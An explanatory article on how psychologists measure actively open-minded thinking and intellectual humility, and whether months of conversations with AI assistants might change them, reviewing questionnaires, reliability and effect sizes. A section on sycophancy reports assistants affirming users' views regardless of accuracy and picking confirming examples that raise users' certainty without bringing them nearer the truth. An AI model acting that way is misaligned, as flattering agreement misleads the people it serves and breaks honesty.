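# Can we measure whether conversations with AI make people more or less open-minded over time?

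## What would it mean for a person to become more open-minded?

Open-mindedness is a person's readiness to consider evidence and arguments against a view they hold, and to change the view if the case against it is good. Psychologists study it mostly under two names. Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) means looking for evidence against one's favoured view and weighing it fairly. Intellectual humility (IH) means recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong and one's knowledge limited. Research on both began before chatbots became common, but it is relevant to them because many people now argue, seek advice and think aloud with AI assistants, and months of these conversations might change how they handle disagreement.

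Suppose Ruth thinks governments should ban single-use plastics, and she argues about it with an assistant several evenings a week for six months. By the end, she might have changed in any of four ways. She might have changed her opinion and oppose the ban. She might still favour it but be less certain, rating her certainty at 60 out of 100 rather than 90. She might be more willing to hear the other side about plastics, and so read the packaging industry's case and ask the assistant for the best argument against her view. Or she might have developed a habit of handling evidence better on any issue, so that she looks for the case against her own view of rent control or a quarrel with her brother, even when she isn't using the assistant.

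Only that last change is a change of disposition, and it can happen independently of the others. A fluent assistant could talk Ruth out of the ban without her weighing the evidence. She could also think very well for six months and still be at 90, because the evidence supported her view. Opinion and certainty can also change separately. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), people discussed policy questions with an assistant. An accuracy-first version changed their opinions about as often as the default version did, but was more likely to lower their confidence.

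### Two traits and a neighbour

The idea of actively open-minded thinking (AOT) comes from Jonathan Baron, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, who divides thinking into search and inference. In *Why teach thinking?* (1993), he describes a search for possibilities (candidate answers), evidence (information that helps determine how strong each possibility is) and goals (the standards that determine whether evidence counts for or against a possibility). For someone buying a car, the possibilities are the cars, the goals include price and reliability, and the evidence comes from magazines, test drives, dealers and friends. Inference is the step from these to a judgement. In *Actively Open-minded Thinking*, a short piece for university teachers, Baron sets three conditions for thinking well: a search thorough enough for the question, fairness to every possibility considered, and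 confidence that fits the search and inferences behind it.

The word "actively" is there because people lean towards answers they already like, which psychologists call myside bias. *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems* (Baron, 2018) describes an experiment in which students wrote down their thoughts on questions such as whether more money for public schools would improve teaching. Most gave more arguments for their own side. When the experimenters pressed them to try harder on both sides, they added many arguments for the other side but very few for their own. They could have thought of these counterarguments earlier but had not looked for them. So open-mindedness is partly a habit, which a regular conversation partner could plausibly strengthen or weaken.

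By Baron's standard, people should also stop searching once the expected benefit of continuing no longer exceeds the cost. If the wrong car would cost a buyer $2,000 and another afternoon of reading has a 5% chance of preventing the mistake, the afternoon is worth up to $100. It is worth nothing if nothing the buyer could read would change the choice. Someone who deliberates forever is not a better thinker by this standard. Most AOT questionnaires, however, measure how people believe they *should* think. UBC Sauder's *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)* describes Baron's own scale as "not a measure of thinking itself".

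*The Psychology of Intellectual Humility* (Leary, 2018) reports that most definitions of intellectual humility involve recognising that one's beliefs might be wrong. Leary also requires that people hold a belief tentatively because they know that the evidence may be thin or flawed, or that they may lack the expertise to judge it. This requirement separates humility from a mere lack of confidence. Psychologists disagree about what else belongs in the definition. The entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists open-mindedness, love of learning and not feeling threatened by one's limits as candidates.

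A person can also be humble about an opinion and still hold it. *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility* summarises the philosopher Hazlett's account, in which two equally well-informed people who forecast different winners of an election can each keep their forecast while giving up the further belief that it is correct. People can be humble about some of their beliefs and arrogant about others, so researchers distinguish general humility from humility about one topic. Ruth's new willingness to hear the case against a plastics ban is topic-specific.

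Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) and intellectual humility (IH) both involve being ready to revise a view and avoiding overconfidence. They differ in that a person can admit to being fallible and still never look anything up. In *Evidence-based scientific thinking and decision-making in everyday life*, Dawson, Julku and colleagues (2024) analysed 22 questionnaire scores from 127 adults using factor analysis, which groups measures whose scores rise and fall together. AOT was grouped with two parts of IH, openness to revising one's viewpoint and lack of intellectual overconfidence. A third part, respect for other people's viewpoints, was grouped with agreeableness and extraversion. The sample is small for so many measures, but the split makes sense because someone can be courteous to people who disagree without weighing their evidence fairly.

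Openness to experience is a broader trait, one of the "Big Five" personality dimensions. *Openness to Experience as a Moderator* describes it as covering curiosity and a taste for art, novelty and unconventional ideas. Dawson and colleagues point out that openness may come without scrutiny. Someone can score high by enjoying experimental theatre and astrology without ever testing astrology's claims. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, found a modest correlation of 0.28 between openness and general humility, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A study that measured only openness could therefore miss changes in open-mindedness.

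### Why neither persuasion nor doubt is enough

Someone who always adopts the last speaker's view changes their mind constantly but fails Baron's test each time, because they unfairly favour the newest possibility. Philosophers call one form of this habit "intellectual servility", which *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate* describes as uncritical, reflexive agreement. If Ruth came to defer to her assistant about everything, counting her changed opinions would mistakenly make her look very open-minded.

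There is some evidence that people with higher AOT are not more credulous. In *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, Stanovich and Toplak gave about 680 people an AOT scale along with measures of trust and suspicion. High AOT scorers were slightly less inclined to accept government claims uncritically (a correlation of −0.19) and less inclined to see hidden forces behind events (−0.26). They were also better at telling true conspiracies from false ones (0.36). People who accepted government claims uncritically tended to reject both true and false conspiracies, while people who saw hidden forces behind events tended to accept both. These modest correlations between questionnaire answers count against the idea that open-mindedness is just a willingness to believe, but they cannot show that raising someone's AOT would make them harder to fool.

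More doubt is no more reliable a sign of improvement than more persuasion. In *Too humble for words*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2023) draws on experiments about the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people rate how well they understand something familiar, such as a zip or a flush toilet, try to explain it step by step, and then rate their understanding again. The second rating is reliably lower. In some versions with public policies, people also moved away from extreme positions, although one attempt to repeat that result failed. The original researchers saw this shift as a gain in humility. Levy accepts that it is humility but argues that it often leaves people worse off. For example, almost everyone who supports vaccination rightly relies on experts rather than on their own understanding of how vaccines work, so finding that they cannot explain the mechanism gives them no reason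 to be less sure.

One could reply that these people were not humble enough, since they still assumed that their own understanding was what counted. Levy considers this reply but instead blames a background belief that responsible people must work everything out for themselves. On either explanation, the drop in confidence is a mistake. Leary notes that experts should be more confident than novices in their own field. He also cites a study in which humbler participants were less confident than others in their wrong answers but not in their right ones, which is the pattern to hope for. If the evidence for a plastics ban is strong and Ruth has examined it well, her confidence should not fall from 90 to 60.

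### States, dispositions and a few numbers

A disposition is a lasting tendency across situations, while a state is how someone thinks or feels at one moment. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, also separate thinking dispositions from capacities such as working memory. The students who did not list counterarguments, though they could, had the capacity but not the disposition. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes trait humility as the whole distribution of a person's more and less humble moments, and one person's humility can vary more from moment to moment than average humility varies between people. A survey given right after a good conversation measures a person's state at that moment. To show that Ruth's disposition had changed, a researcher would have to find that the whole distribution had shifted, on other topics and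 on ordinary days.

Mahjabin and Baten had 400 people answer six questions about their general humility, on a seven-point scale, before and after a chat with an AI. One group chatted about intellectual humility and the other about something unrelated.

*Reliability* is how consistently a measure scores the same person. The six answers were consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.86 out of 1. In the group that had the unrelated chat, scores before and after it correlated at 0.90, but this is little evidence of stability over months because only a conversation separated the two measurements. *Validity* is whether a measure captures the trait it is named for. A highly reliable questionnaire can still lack validity. For example, it could rank people identically every week but measure how much they like to appear modest.

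The *standard deviation* describes how widely scores spread around their average, and here it was 0.76 points at the start. An *effect size d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by a standard deviation. The group that discussed humility gained 0.19 points more than the other, and dividing that by 0.76 gives a d of about 0.25. The published effect size (Hedges' g, a close relative of d) is 0.46, which is consistent with dividing by the much smaller standard deviation of individual *gains*. This makes the same result look nearly twice as large, so readers can't interpret a d without knowing which standard deviation was used.

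A trial with hundreds of people could detect an effect too small to confirm in Ruth alone. The usual formula for the noise in one person's change score is the standard deviation times √(2 × (1 − reliability)), which here is 0.76 × √(2 × 0.136), or about 0.40 points. By the conventional 95% criterion, a person's score has to change by 1.96 times that amount, about 0.78 points, to count as more than noise. That is four times the average difference between the groups.

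### How an assistant could push either way

Sycophancy in AI is an assistant's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or avoid challenging them even when disagreement would serve them better. Researchers have measured it in very different ways. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, list agreeing with false claims, endorsing a user's conduct in a quarrel, supporting existing political views, and failing to question how the user frames a problem. For their own experiments, they define it as actively affirming the user's views and reasoning, whether or not the user is right. They compare a sycophantic assistant, which affirms the user's view, with a neutral one, which presents several perspectives without taking a side, and a challenging one, which questions the view and offers counterarguments.

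An assistant's default behavior is not necessarily neutral in this sense. The default model that Naveed and Fain tested agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 54.8% when told to prioritize accuracy and 89.5% when told to prioritize agreement.

The argument that such an assistant narrows people's thinking does not require the user to be biased. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, imagine a perfectly rational reasoner who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule: the probability of each hypothesis h after seeing examples d₁ to dₙ is proportional to

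p(h) × p(d₁ | h) × … × p(dₙ | h),

that is, its starting probability times how well it predicts each example. If the examples come from the world at large, the product comes to favour the truth. A sycophantic assistant instead picks examples that fit the hypothesis the user has just stated. Suppose the hidden rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 is "all even", and the user guesses "goes up by two". The assistant offers 8-10-12. That fits the guess, so the user grows surer; 2-8-14 would have exposed the error. Each such user becomes more confident and gets no closer to the truth.

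This reasoner weighs every example fairly, and the reasoner's habits are no worse at the end than at the start. The problem is the selection of examples. Sycophancy could therefore raise Ruth's certainty about plastics for months without changing her disposition. Her disposition would suffer only if something else happened, such as her no longer looking elsewhere because the assistant always seemed to settle the matter, or coming to expect that her first idea would survive. An actively open-minded user might also ask how the assistant chose its examples, but people rarely do this even with their own reading. As Baron notes, they select evidence that suits their views and then revise their beliefs as if it had reached them at random.

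An assistant could also make Ruth more open-minded. It can produce the best objections to a plastics ban in seconds, and by Baron's stopping rule, the less effort a search takes, the more searching is justified. An assistant that asked for reasons on the other side would be repeating the prompt that worked on the students, and Ruth might eventually start asking herself for them. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some early attempts to make people aware of their intellectual limits seemed to backfire by making them defensive, and later work had more success when it also reassured people that being wrong was acceptable. An assistant that challenged Ruth might therefore harden her views by making her feel attacked, while a warm one that agreed with her first might make her secure enough to listen to an objection, if it went on to raise one.

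## How well do questionnaires measure actively open-minded thinking?

A researcher who wanted to know whether six months with an assistant had changed Ruth's habits would probably start with a questionnaire, because hundreds of people can complete one in minutes and repeat it later. Psychologists have been refining AOT questionnaires for more than 25 years, but they designed them mainly to compare people with one another rather than to track changes in the same people over time.

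### Four scales and one respondent

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West published the first widely used scale of actively open-minded thinking in 1997 and its best-known version, with 41 items, in 2007. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 6 (agree strongly). Some statements concern evidence, such as "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs". Others concern tolerance, such as "I consider myself broad-minded and tolerant of other people's lifestyles". The scale mixes the two because Stanovich and West borrowed items from older questionnaires on dogmatism, openness and black-and-white thinking. *Psychometric properties of the Actively Open-minded Thinking scale* (Janssen, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2020) found 36 studies from 2007 to 2019 that had used all or part of the scale. Cronbach's alpha for the full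 version ranged from 0.70 to 0.92.

Forty-one items are a lot for people to answer repeatedly. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (Haran, Ritov and Mellers, 2013) used only seven, mostly about changing one's mind in response to evidence. For example, agreeing that "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" lowers the score. Participants estimated and predicted uncertain quantities. Those with higher AOT scores collected more information, which helped them perform better. Neither grit nor enjoyment of thinking predicted performance.

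A Finnish study, *Actively open-minded thinking* (Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman, 2018), reduced the scale to 17 items. The shorter scale kept items about evidence and tolerance, and some about hostility, such as "My blood boils over whenever a person stubbornly refuses to admit he's wrong". The study's 2,735 volunteers answered all 41 items, so the three versions can be compared using the same answers.

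| | 41 items | 17 items | 7 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Correlation with the 41-item scale | – | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Correlation with supernatural beliefs | −0.31 | −0.32 | −0.43 |
| Correlation with the Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Correlation with social competence | 0.21 | 0.19 | −0.10 |

The 17-item version closely reproduces the long scale, so Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman recommend it for measuring AOT overall. The seven-item version is less reliable, but it better predicts scepticism and scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of trick questions with tempting wrong answers. It also no longer correlates positively with social competence (a combination of measures of empathy, social intelligence and friendship), which is arguably an advantage for a study of how Ruth handles evidence.

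*On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2020) uses an eight-item scale focused on evidence, the AOT-E. Agreeing with the item "No one can talk me out of something I know is right" lowers a person's score. Among 375 American online workers, the scale's alpha was 0.87, and scores correlated at −0.36 with conspiracy beliefs, −0.40 with paranormal beliefs and 0.65 with acceptance of scientific claims, such as evolution. In a sample closer to the national population, alpha fell to 0.72 and the correlations weakened to −0.20, −0.14 and 0.40. In a third study, which used slightly different wording, the correlation with scientific beliefs was 0.46 among Democrats but only 0.19 among Republicans, so the same score may mean different things in different groups.

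Suppose Ruth completes the 11-item scale that UBC Sauder lists as the current version of Baron's questionnaire, with answers from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). She answers 4 to "People should search actively for reasons why they might be wrong" and gets 4 points. She answers 1 to "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". This item is reverse-scored, so she gets 6 − 1 = 5 points. She answers 4 to a statement about staying loyal to one's beliefs despite contrary evidence, which is also reverse-scored, so she gets 6 − 4 = 2 points. If she gets 35 points on the other eight items, her total is 46 and her score is the average, 46 ÷ 11, or about 4.18.

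### One trait or several?

Adding up the answers makes sense only if the items measure roughly the same thing, and a high alpha does not guarantee this. If *k* items correlate with one another at an average of *r*, alpha is approximately

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

which rises as the scale gets longer. Working backwards from the Finnish figures, the 41 items needed an average correlation of only about 0.11 to reach an alpha of 0.83. The seven items averaged about 0.18. The short scale is less reliable because it is short, even though its items are more closely related.

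Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman found that a model with a single trait fitted the answers badly. A model with four related factors, and no general trait above them, fitted better. Two factors concerned knowledge (avoiding dogmatism and being willing to change one's mind in the face of facts), and two concerned people (tolerating different ways of living and refusing to judge others by their opinions). Willingness to change one's mind correlated at −0.44 with supernatural beliefs, while tolerance was almost unrelated to them (0.04). The underlying factors for willingness to change one's mind and refusing to judge others correlated at only 0.08.

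Janssen and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion using two samples of 930 and 509 Dutch students. They used Mokken scale analysis, which tests whether items can put people in a consistent order from low to high on one trait. Its coefficient, H, should be at least 0.3, but it was about 0.10 for the 41 items in both samples, and the researchers could not find an adequate shorter set. The four-factor, 17-item model did not fit their data well either. Janssen and colleagues compare the total score to a sum of someone's social status, job satisfaction, motivation to eat healthily and interest in politics. Such a sum could be reliable and even predict debt, but it would not describe a trait.

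An assistant might lead Ruth to think more kindly of people who oppose a plastics ban without making her more willing to read their evidence. Her total on the long scale would still rise.

Stanovich and Toplak agree that the 41-item scale was "quite a conceptual amalgam". They have since removed the items on dogmatism, black-and-white thinking and openness that made up most of three of the four Finnish factors. They now recommend a 13-item scale, for which they report an alpha of 0.84 and one dominant factor. These estimates are promising, but they don't test the new scale itself, because they come from older answers to 12 of the items, several of which have since been reworded. The Dutch results may also somewhat understate how well the items distinguish people, because first-year students of similar age and education probably differ less from one another than the general public does. Still,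 the case for adding the answers into one score is much stronger for a short scale about evidence than for the original 41 items.

### What "belief" brings to mind

Even a scale that measures one trait can favour some respondents over others. Stanovich and Toplak became suspicious when other researchers reported correlations of around −0.6 to −0.7 between AOT and religiosity, because their own studies had usually found −0.25 to −0.40. The studies with the stronger correlations had used short scales in which at least half the items asked about revising one's "beliefs", compared with only about a quarter to a third in the longer scales.

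Stanovich and Toplak attribute this to respondents having to decide which belief the item refers to. A secular person may think of something trivial, such as which supermarket has the better deli counter, and readily agree to revise it. A religious person may think of God. The comparison is unfair because the secular person might be just as stubborn about a serious commitment. Stanovich and Toplak imagine asking someone who says they would always follow the evidence whether they would reconsider their vote against Trump in 2020. They admit that they overlooked the problem for years, perhaps because everyone writing the items was secular.

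Pennycook and colleagues tested the wording by randomly giving 539 people either the original AOT-E or a version that mostly replaced "beliefs" with "opinions". The correlation with religious belief was −0.42 for the original and −0.20 for the revision, but correlations with conspiracy and paranormal beliefs did not weaken. The new wording therefore seems to have removed something specific to religion while preserving the scale's ability to predict poorly supported beliefs. The researchers also altered two items in other ways, so the change from "beliefs" to "opinions" may not explain the whole difference. They also note that people may find opinions easier to give up because they think of them as matters of taste.

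Some older items were more obviously slanted. One asked whether people should look to religious authorities for moral decisions, and agreeing lowered the score, but no matching item asked about deferring to a secular authority, such as a university bioethicist. Stanovich and Toplak removed such items and avoided the word "belief" in their 13-item scale. Baron's 11-item scale mostly refers to "conclusions", but two items still mention "beliefs". One is the loyalty item on which Ruth scored 2. If she goes to church, she may have been thinking of her faith when she answered. After months of discussing plastics with an assistant, she might think of her beliefs about plastics instead, and her answer could change even though her habits had not.

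### Do high scorers favour their own side less?

Baron's account puts fairness to opposing views at the centre of AOT, so people with high scores should show less myside bias. Stanovich and Toplak found no such relationship in most of the evidence they reviewed. In a 2003 study, they asked people to write arguments on several issues. Participants produced more arguments for their own side, but the size of this imbalance was unrelated to their AOT scores. A 2007 study also found no significant relationship, either when people generated arguments or when they evaluated evidence. In a study by Kahan and Corbin, liberals and conservatives with high AOT scores disagreed more about climate change than those with low scores. A later study found neither a wider nor a narrower gap among people with high scores.

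Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman disagree, writing that research has confirmed that the scale measures the absence of myside bias. They cite a 1997 study in which people with higher scores were better at judging the quality of arguments objectively. In their own sample of 50 people, the two knowledge factors were related to performance on the same kind of task, while the two factors about people were not. Part of the disagreement is over how to read a 2008 study by Stanovich and West, which both pairs of researchers cite. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman say that it found less favouritism among high scorers, whereas Stanovich describes the relationship as negligible.

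The tasks may also measure different things. Judging arguments well takes general skill as well as fairness, so a correlation with AOT doesn't necessarily mean that high scorers treat the two sides more equally. The larger and more direct body of evidence supports Stanovich and Toplak, although some of it comes from their own laboratory.

They suggest that the strength of the belief explains the pattern. AOT does predict *belief bias*, in which ordinary knowledge interferes with logic. For example, people often accept the argument "all living things need water; roses need water; therefore roses are living things" because its conclusion is true, even though it doesn't follow from the premises. It is much easier to set aside what one knows about roses than a moral or political conviction. Baron's similar explanation is that people may sincerely endorse good thinking and practise it on most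 subjects, but not on those where they are strongly committed.

A general questionnaire may also be a poor predictor of how open-minded someone will be about a particular issue. Stanovich and Toplak report that people who show strong myside bias on one issue do not tend to show it on others, and that some issues reliably provoke more bias than others. Ruth's score of 4.18 may therefore be a poor guide to how she would treat the packaging industry's evidence. To find out, researchers would have to show her the evidence and see how she treated it, as task-based measures try to do.

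### From endorsing a standard to choosing an action

Most AOT items are about what good thinking is, so Ruth can agree that people should look for reasons they might be wrong but never look for any herself. She might also choose the answer she thinks will make a good impression. In *Development and initial validation of a situational judgment test*, Erceg, Vrhovnik and colleagues (2025) tried to get closer to behaviour by describing everyday situations and asking people to choose among possible responses.

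In one scenario, a person who is happy at work gets an offer to do the same job elsewhere for 10% more pay, and has four days to answer. Accepting immediately earns 1 point. Talking to an acquaintance at the other company and then deciding quickly earns 2. Researching the company, speaking to its employees and weighing up both jobs earns 3. Other scenarios test whether people look for evidence against the option they prefer, or become less certain when they learn something new. In one of these, a wine enthusiast who believes a daily glass is healthy hears about research suggesting the opposite.

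Psychology students wrote 61 scenarios, from which Erceg and colleagues selected 20 for their first study. They kept 13 for the second, and the final version has 16. In three Croatian studies, with 156, 379 and 128 people, scores on the versions tested correlated with scores on Baron's 11-item scale at 0.42, 0.42 and 0.40. In an American sample of 173 people, the correlation was only 0.27. Erceg and colleagues suggest that cultural differences or hurried reading by paid online participants might explain the lower figure.

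The second study compared what the test and the ordinary questionnaire predict:

| | Situational test | 11-item questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting misinformation | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Overconfidence | −0.29 | −0.41 |
| Conspiracy mentality | −0.22 | −0.37 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The questionnaire did better on every measure. When the researchers used both instruments together to predict the first three outcomes, the situational test did not improve the predictions by a statistically significant amount. They reasonably interpret this as a sign that both measure the same disposition, but it also means that the situational test, which is longer, showed no predictive advantage. It may do better with outcomes that are closer to behaviour. Among 212 managers, scores on three workplace scenarios correlated at 0.22 with how effective their subordinates judged them to be at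 making decisions.

People can still endorse thinking that they wouldn't do, because choosing a response on a screen is much easier than spending four days investigating an employer. The job and wine scenarios also ask what the respondent *should* do, which again invites people to state a standard. Erceg and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot identify overthinking, because they deliberately chose important decisions for which more thought is sensible. If an assistant led Ruth to deliberate endlessly over trivial choices, the test could not detect it.

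### Could these scales detect a change?

A scale can track change only if people who haven't changed get similar scores each time they take it. Erceg and colleagues asked 71 people from their second study to retake both the 11-item questionnaire and the 13-item situational test after about a month. Scores from the two sittings correlated at 0.78 for the questionnaire and 0.64 for the situational test. These figures are imprecise because the sample was so small. The 95% confidence intervals run from roughly 0.67 to 0.86 for the questionnaire and from 0.48 to 0.76 for the situational test.

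They are still enough to estimate how much one person's score would have to change to count as more than noise. Questionnaire scores had a standard deviation of 0.48, so the same calculation as for the six humility questions gives about 0.62 points. Ruth's score would have to rise from 4.18 to at least 4.80 on a scale that ends at 5. On the situational test, which is scored from 1 to 3, the change would have to be about 0.43. The average scores were 4.07 on the questionnaire and 2.31 on the test, so an average person would have to gain roughly two-thirds of the points still available on either one. Someone who already has the highest score cannot show any improvement, even in a large trial.

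Some items leave much less room for improvement than others. On the six-point scale that Janssen and colleagues used, the first group of Dutch students averaged 5.01 for "A person should always consider new possibilities" but only 3.00, after reverse scoring, for "No one can talk me out of something I know is right". Scores on an item that almost everyone endorses can easily fall but can hardly rise, so a scale full of such items would be better at detecting harm from an AI assistant than benefit.

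Fairer wording can push scores closer to the ceiling. In the experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, scores averaged 56.7 out of 100 when the items asked about beliefs and 65.5 in the fairer version, which asked about opinions. That still leaves considerable room for scores to rise. In the situational test, the scenarios about looking for contrary evidence left the most room, with an average of 1.95 out of 3, but the four used in the second study were also the least consistent with one another. Adding three more scenarios raised consistency from 0.39 to 0.67 on an index similar to alpha.

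There is some evidence that the situational test can detect change. Erceg and colleagues report that they had earlier given the 13-item version to the same people three times while testing a computer game and an online module designed to teach AOT. Scores rose after the teaching. However, the lessons taught the standard that the test rewards, so participants may have become better thinkers or just better at recognising the three-point answer. An assistant that often praised open-mindedness could raise Ruth's score in the same way.

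## How well do questionnaires measure intellectual humility?

AOT questionnaires mostly measure what people believe good thinking is. People filling in a humility questionnaire have to describe their own failings, which they may be unwilling or unable to do accurately. *The Validity of the General Intellectual Humility Scale* (Westbrook, 2022) identified 15 questionnaires that treat humility as a lasting trait, only ten of which had published validation studies. Four of those ten are the most likely choices for a study of someone like Ruth.

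### What the main scales contain

The shortest questionnaire is the six-item general scale that Mark Leary and colleagues published in 2017. People rate statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong" from 1 (not at all like me) to 5 (very much like me). The statements are about thoughts rather than behavior, which fits Leary's definition. None is reverse-scored, so someone who agrees with everything gets the highest possible score.

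The Comprehensive scale, from Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse's *Intellectual Humility Scale* (2016), is broader, with 22 items in four subscales. Five items measure openness to revising one's views ("I am willing to change my opinions on the basis of compelling reason"), and six measure respect for other people's views ("I am willing to hear others out, even if I disagree with them"). The other 11 are reverse-scored. Six of them measure overconfidence ("My ideas are usually better than other people's ideas"), and five measure how much disagreement hurts ("it feels like a personal attack"). A habit of agreeing with statements therefore raises scores on two subscales and lowers them on the other two. These effects mostly cancel out in the total score, but they still distort the separate subscale scores.

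Rick Hoyle, Leary and colleagues wrote a topic-specific scale with nine items, or three in the short form. The items have a blank for the issue, so for Ruth one would read "My views about plastics today may someday turn out to be wrong".

Megan Haggard and colleagues based their limitations-owning scale on a philosophical view that humility means noticing one's intellectual limits and taking responsibility for them. Its 12 items cover owning one's limitations ("I am quick to admit that I was wrong"), appropriate discomfort with them, and love of learning.

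Westbrook's review gives these figures from the original studies:

| Scale | Items | Subscales | Cronbach's alpha | Test-retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leary (general) | 6 | none | 0.73–0.87 | none reported |
| Comprehensive | 22 | 4 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.75 after one month, 0.70 after three |
| Hoyle (topic-specific) | 9 | none | 0.88–0.96 | none reported |
| Hoyle, short form | 3 | none | 0.77–0.88 | none reported |
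| Haggard (limitations-owning) | 12 | 3 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.75 after five months |

With a retest correlation of 0.75, Ruth's score would have to move by about 1.4 standard deviations to count as more than noise, by the formula used earlier for one person's change score. The missing retest figures for Leary's and Hoyle's scales matter more for a long study, because without them researchers don't know how much scores drift over months when nobody intervenes, and would have to learn it from a control group.

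### How far the scales agree

Scales with similar names may measure different things. In *Intellectual Humility*, Knöchelmann, Kemmer and Cohrs (2026) gave four such scales to 698 people who resembled the German population in age, gender and education. Three were the Leary, Comprehensive and Hoyle scales. The fourth, by the philosopher Mark Alfano and colleagues, has 23 items on open-mindedness, modesty, willingness to be corrected, and interest in unfamiliar ideas. For the Hoyle scale, which is topic-specific, participants chose an issue on which they had a clear opinion: gendered language, rent caps, or an end to building single-family houses.

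| Correlation with | Comprehensive | Leary | Alfano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leary | 0.47 | – | – |
| Alfano | 0.68 | 0.37 | – |
| Hoyle (topic-specific) | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

The Leary and Comprehensive scales both measure general humility, but their correlation is a modest 0.47. It rises to 0.71 in a statistical model that allows for measurement error, so the two scales seem to measure partly the same thing but are not interchangeable. In Westbrook's review, Haggard's scale has similar correlations with both, at 0.52 with the Comprehensive scale and 0.43 with Leary's. The topic-specific scale is less closely related to these general scales, as we would expect if people can be humble about one topic, such as rent caps, and arrogant about others.

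Parts of the same scale can also correlate weakly with each other. In the German sample, openness to revising one's views correlated at 0.63 with respect for others' views but at only 0.23 with lack of overconfidence, so two people with the same Comprehensive total could be humble in different ways. Dawson and colleagues found that respect belongs with agreeableness, which is another reason to report the subscales separately. *Metacognitive and Interpersonal Intellectual Humility Are Asymmetrically Associated with Well-Being* (2026) makes the same distinction between recognising one's own limits and appreciating other people's intellects, and according to its title, the two relate differently to well-being.

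The choice of scale can change a study's conclusion, so a researcher who uses only one could be misled. Knöchelmann and colleagues tested whether humble people feel less hostile towards political opponents, after adjusting for other traits. People with high topic-specific scores showed slightly less hostility (a standardised coefficient of −0.13), while people with high total scores on the Comprehensive scale showed slightly more (0.13). The two results aren't fully comparable, because the first measured hostility towards people on the other side of the chosen issue and the second measured hostility towards supporters of a disliked party.

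### Can an arrogant person score as humble?

People's ratings of their own humility are open to doubt, a problem that Rudnev, Rodriguez de la Rosa and colleagues (2026) call the "humility paradox" in *Measuring intellectual humility through situated behavior*. Arrogant people may sincerely believe that they are open to correction, while humble people may rate themselves lower because they notice their lapses. In the worst case, the highest scorers would be among the least humble.

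Westbrook explains how this could happen without anyone lying. Suppose Ruth dismisses every study from the packaging industry as propaganda. When she reads an item about changing her mind "in the face of good reasons", she doesn't think of those studies, because she never counted them as good reasons. She remembers the times she did change her mind and rates herself highly. If months of conversation taught her to notice what she had been dismissing, her score could fall even though her thinking had improved.

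One reply is that good questionnaires avoid direct questions about how humble people are. Their items concern tendencies that reveal humility indirectly, as Mahjabin and Baten point out. Alfano and colleagues wrote the items in *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility* with the paradox in mind. One of these items is "I like to be the smartest person in the room", which a vain person might happily endorse.

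Questionnaires measure intellectual humility better with some items than with others. An arrogant person can agree that their ideas are usually better than other people's, because they believe it. But hardly anyone, arrogant or not, would deny being willing to change their mind for a compelling reason. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) reports that over 70% of participants chose the highest answer on items about openness to new information and revising beliefs given evidence, which averaged about 4.6 out of 5. Items about whether one's own views might be as flawed as other people's, and whether one's sources of information might be poor, averaged about 3.4. The second kind is probably more informative, and it leaves more room for scores to rise.

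Researchers also reply that humility scores have little to do with social desirability, the tendency to present oneself favourably. In the original studies, the correlation was 0.03 for Leary's scale, between −0.02 and −0.16 for Hoyle's, and at most 0.18 for the Comprehensive scale. The German figures support this less well, because the Leary and Comprehensive scales both correlated at 0.23 with a tendency to emphasise one's good qualities, though Hoyle's did not (0.05). The strongest correlation was 0.49, between Haggard's scale and self-deceptive enhancement, which means sincerely holding an inflated view of oneself.

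That last figure is the most relevant to the paradox. Most checks for social desirability are designed to detect people who want to impress others. The Ruth who dismisses industry studies isn't trying to impress anyone, so she could easily pass such a check. A low correlation therefore rules out humility that people fake to impress others, but not humility that they mistakenly believe they have.

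Bowes (2019), in *Expanding the Nomological Network of Intellectual Humility*, tested whether people low in humility overestimate their abilities, and found little consistent evidence of this in a sample of 573. This counts against the idea that low scorers are unaware of their limits, but it isn't conclusive, because Bowes used humility questionnaires to identify them. Any arrogant people who rated themselves as humble would have been counted as high scorers.

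### Do high scorers behave more humbly?

The best answer to the paradox would be strong evidence that people with high scores act differently. Mahjabin and Baten note that scores correlate with seeking information, judging arguments and admitting limitations. However, most of these correlations are small.

In studies by Tenelle Porter and Karina Schumann, which Westbrook reviews, participants could read arguments for or against their own view. People who scored higher on Porter and Schumann's own nine-item humility scale had a stronger preference for opposing arguments, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.29. Squaring those correlations shows that humility scores accounted for about 3% to 8% of the variation in that preference. Curiosity could explain part of this link, since unfamiliar arguments are more interesting than familiar ones.

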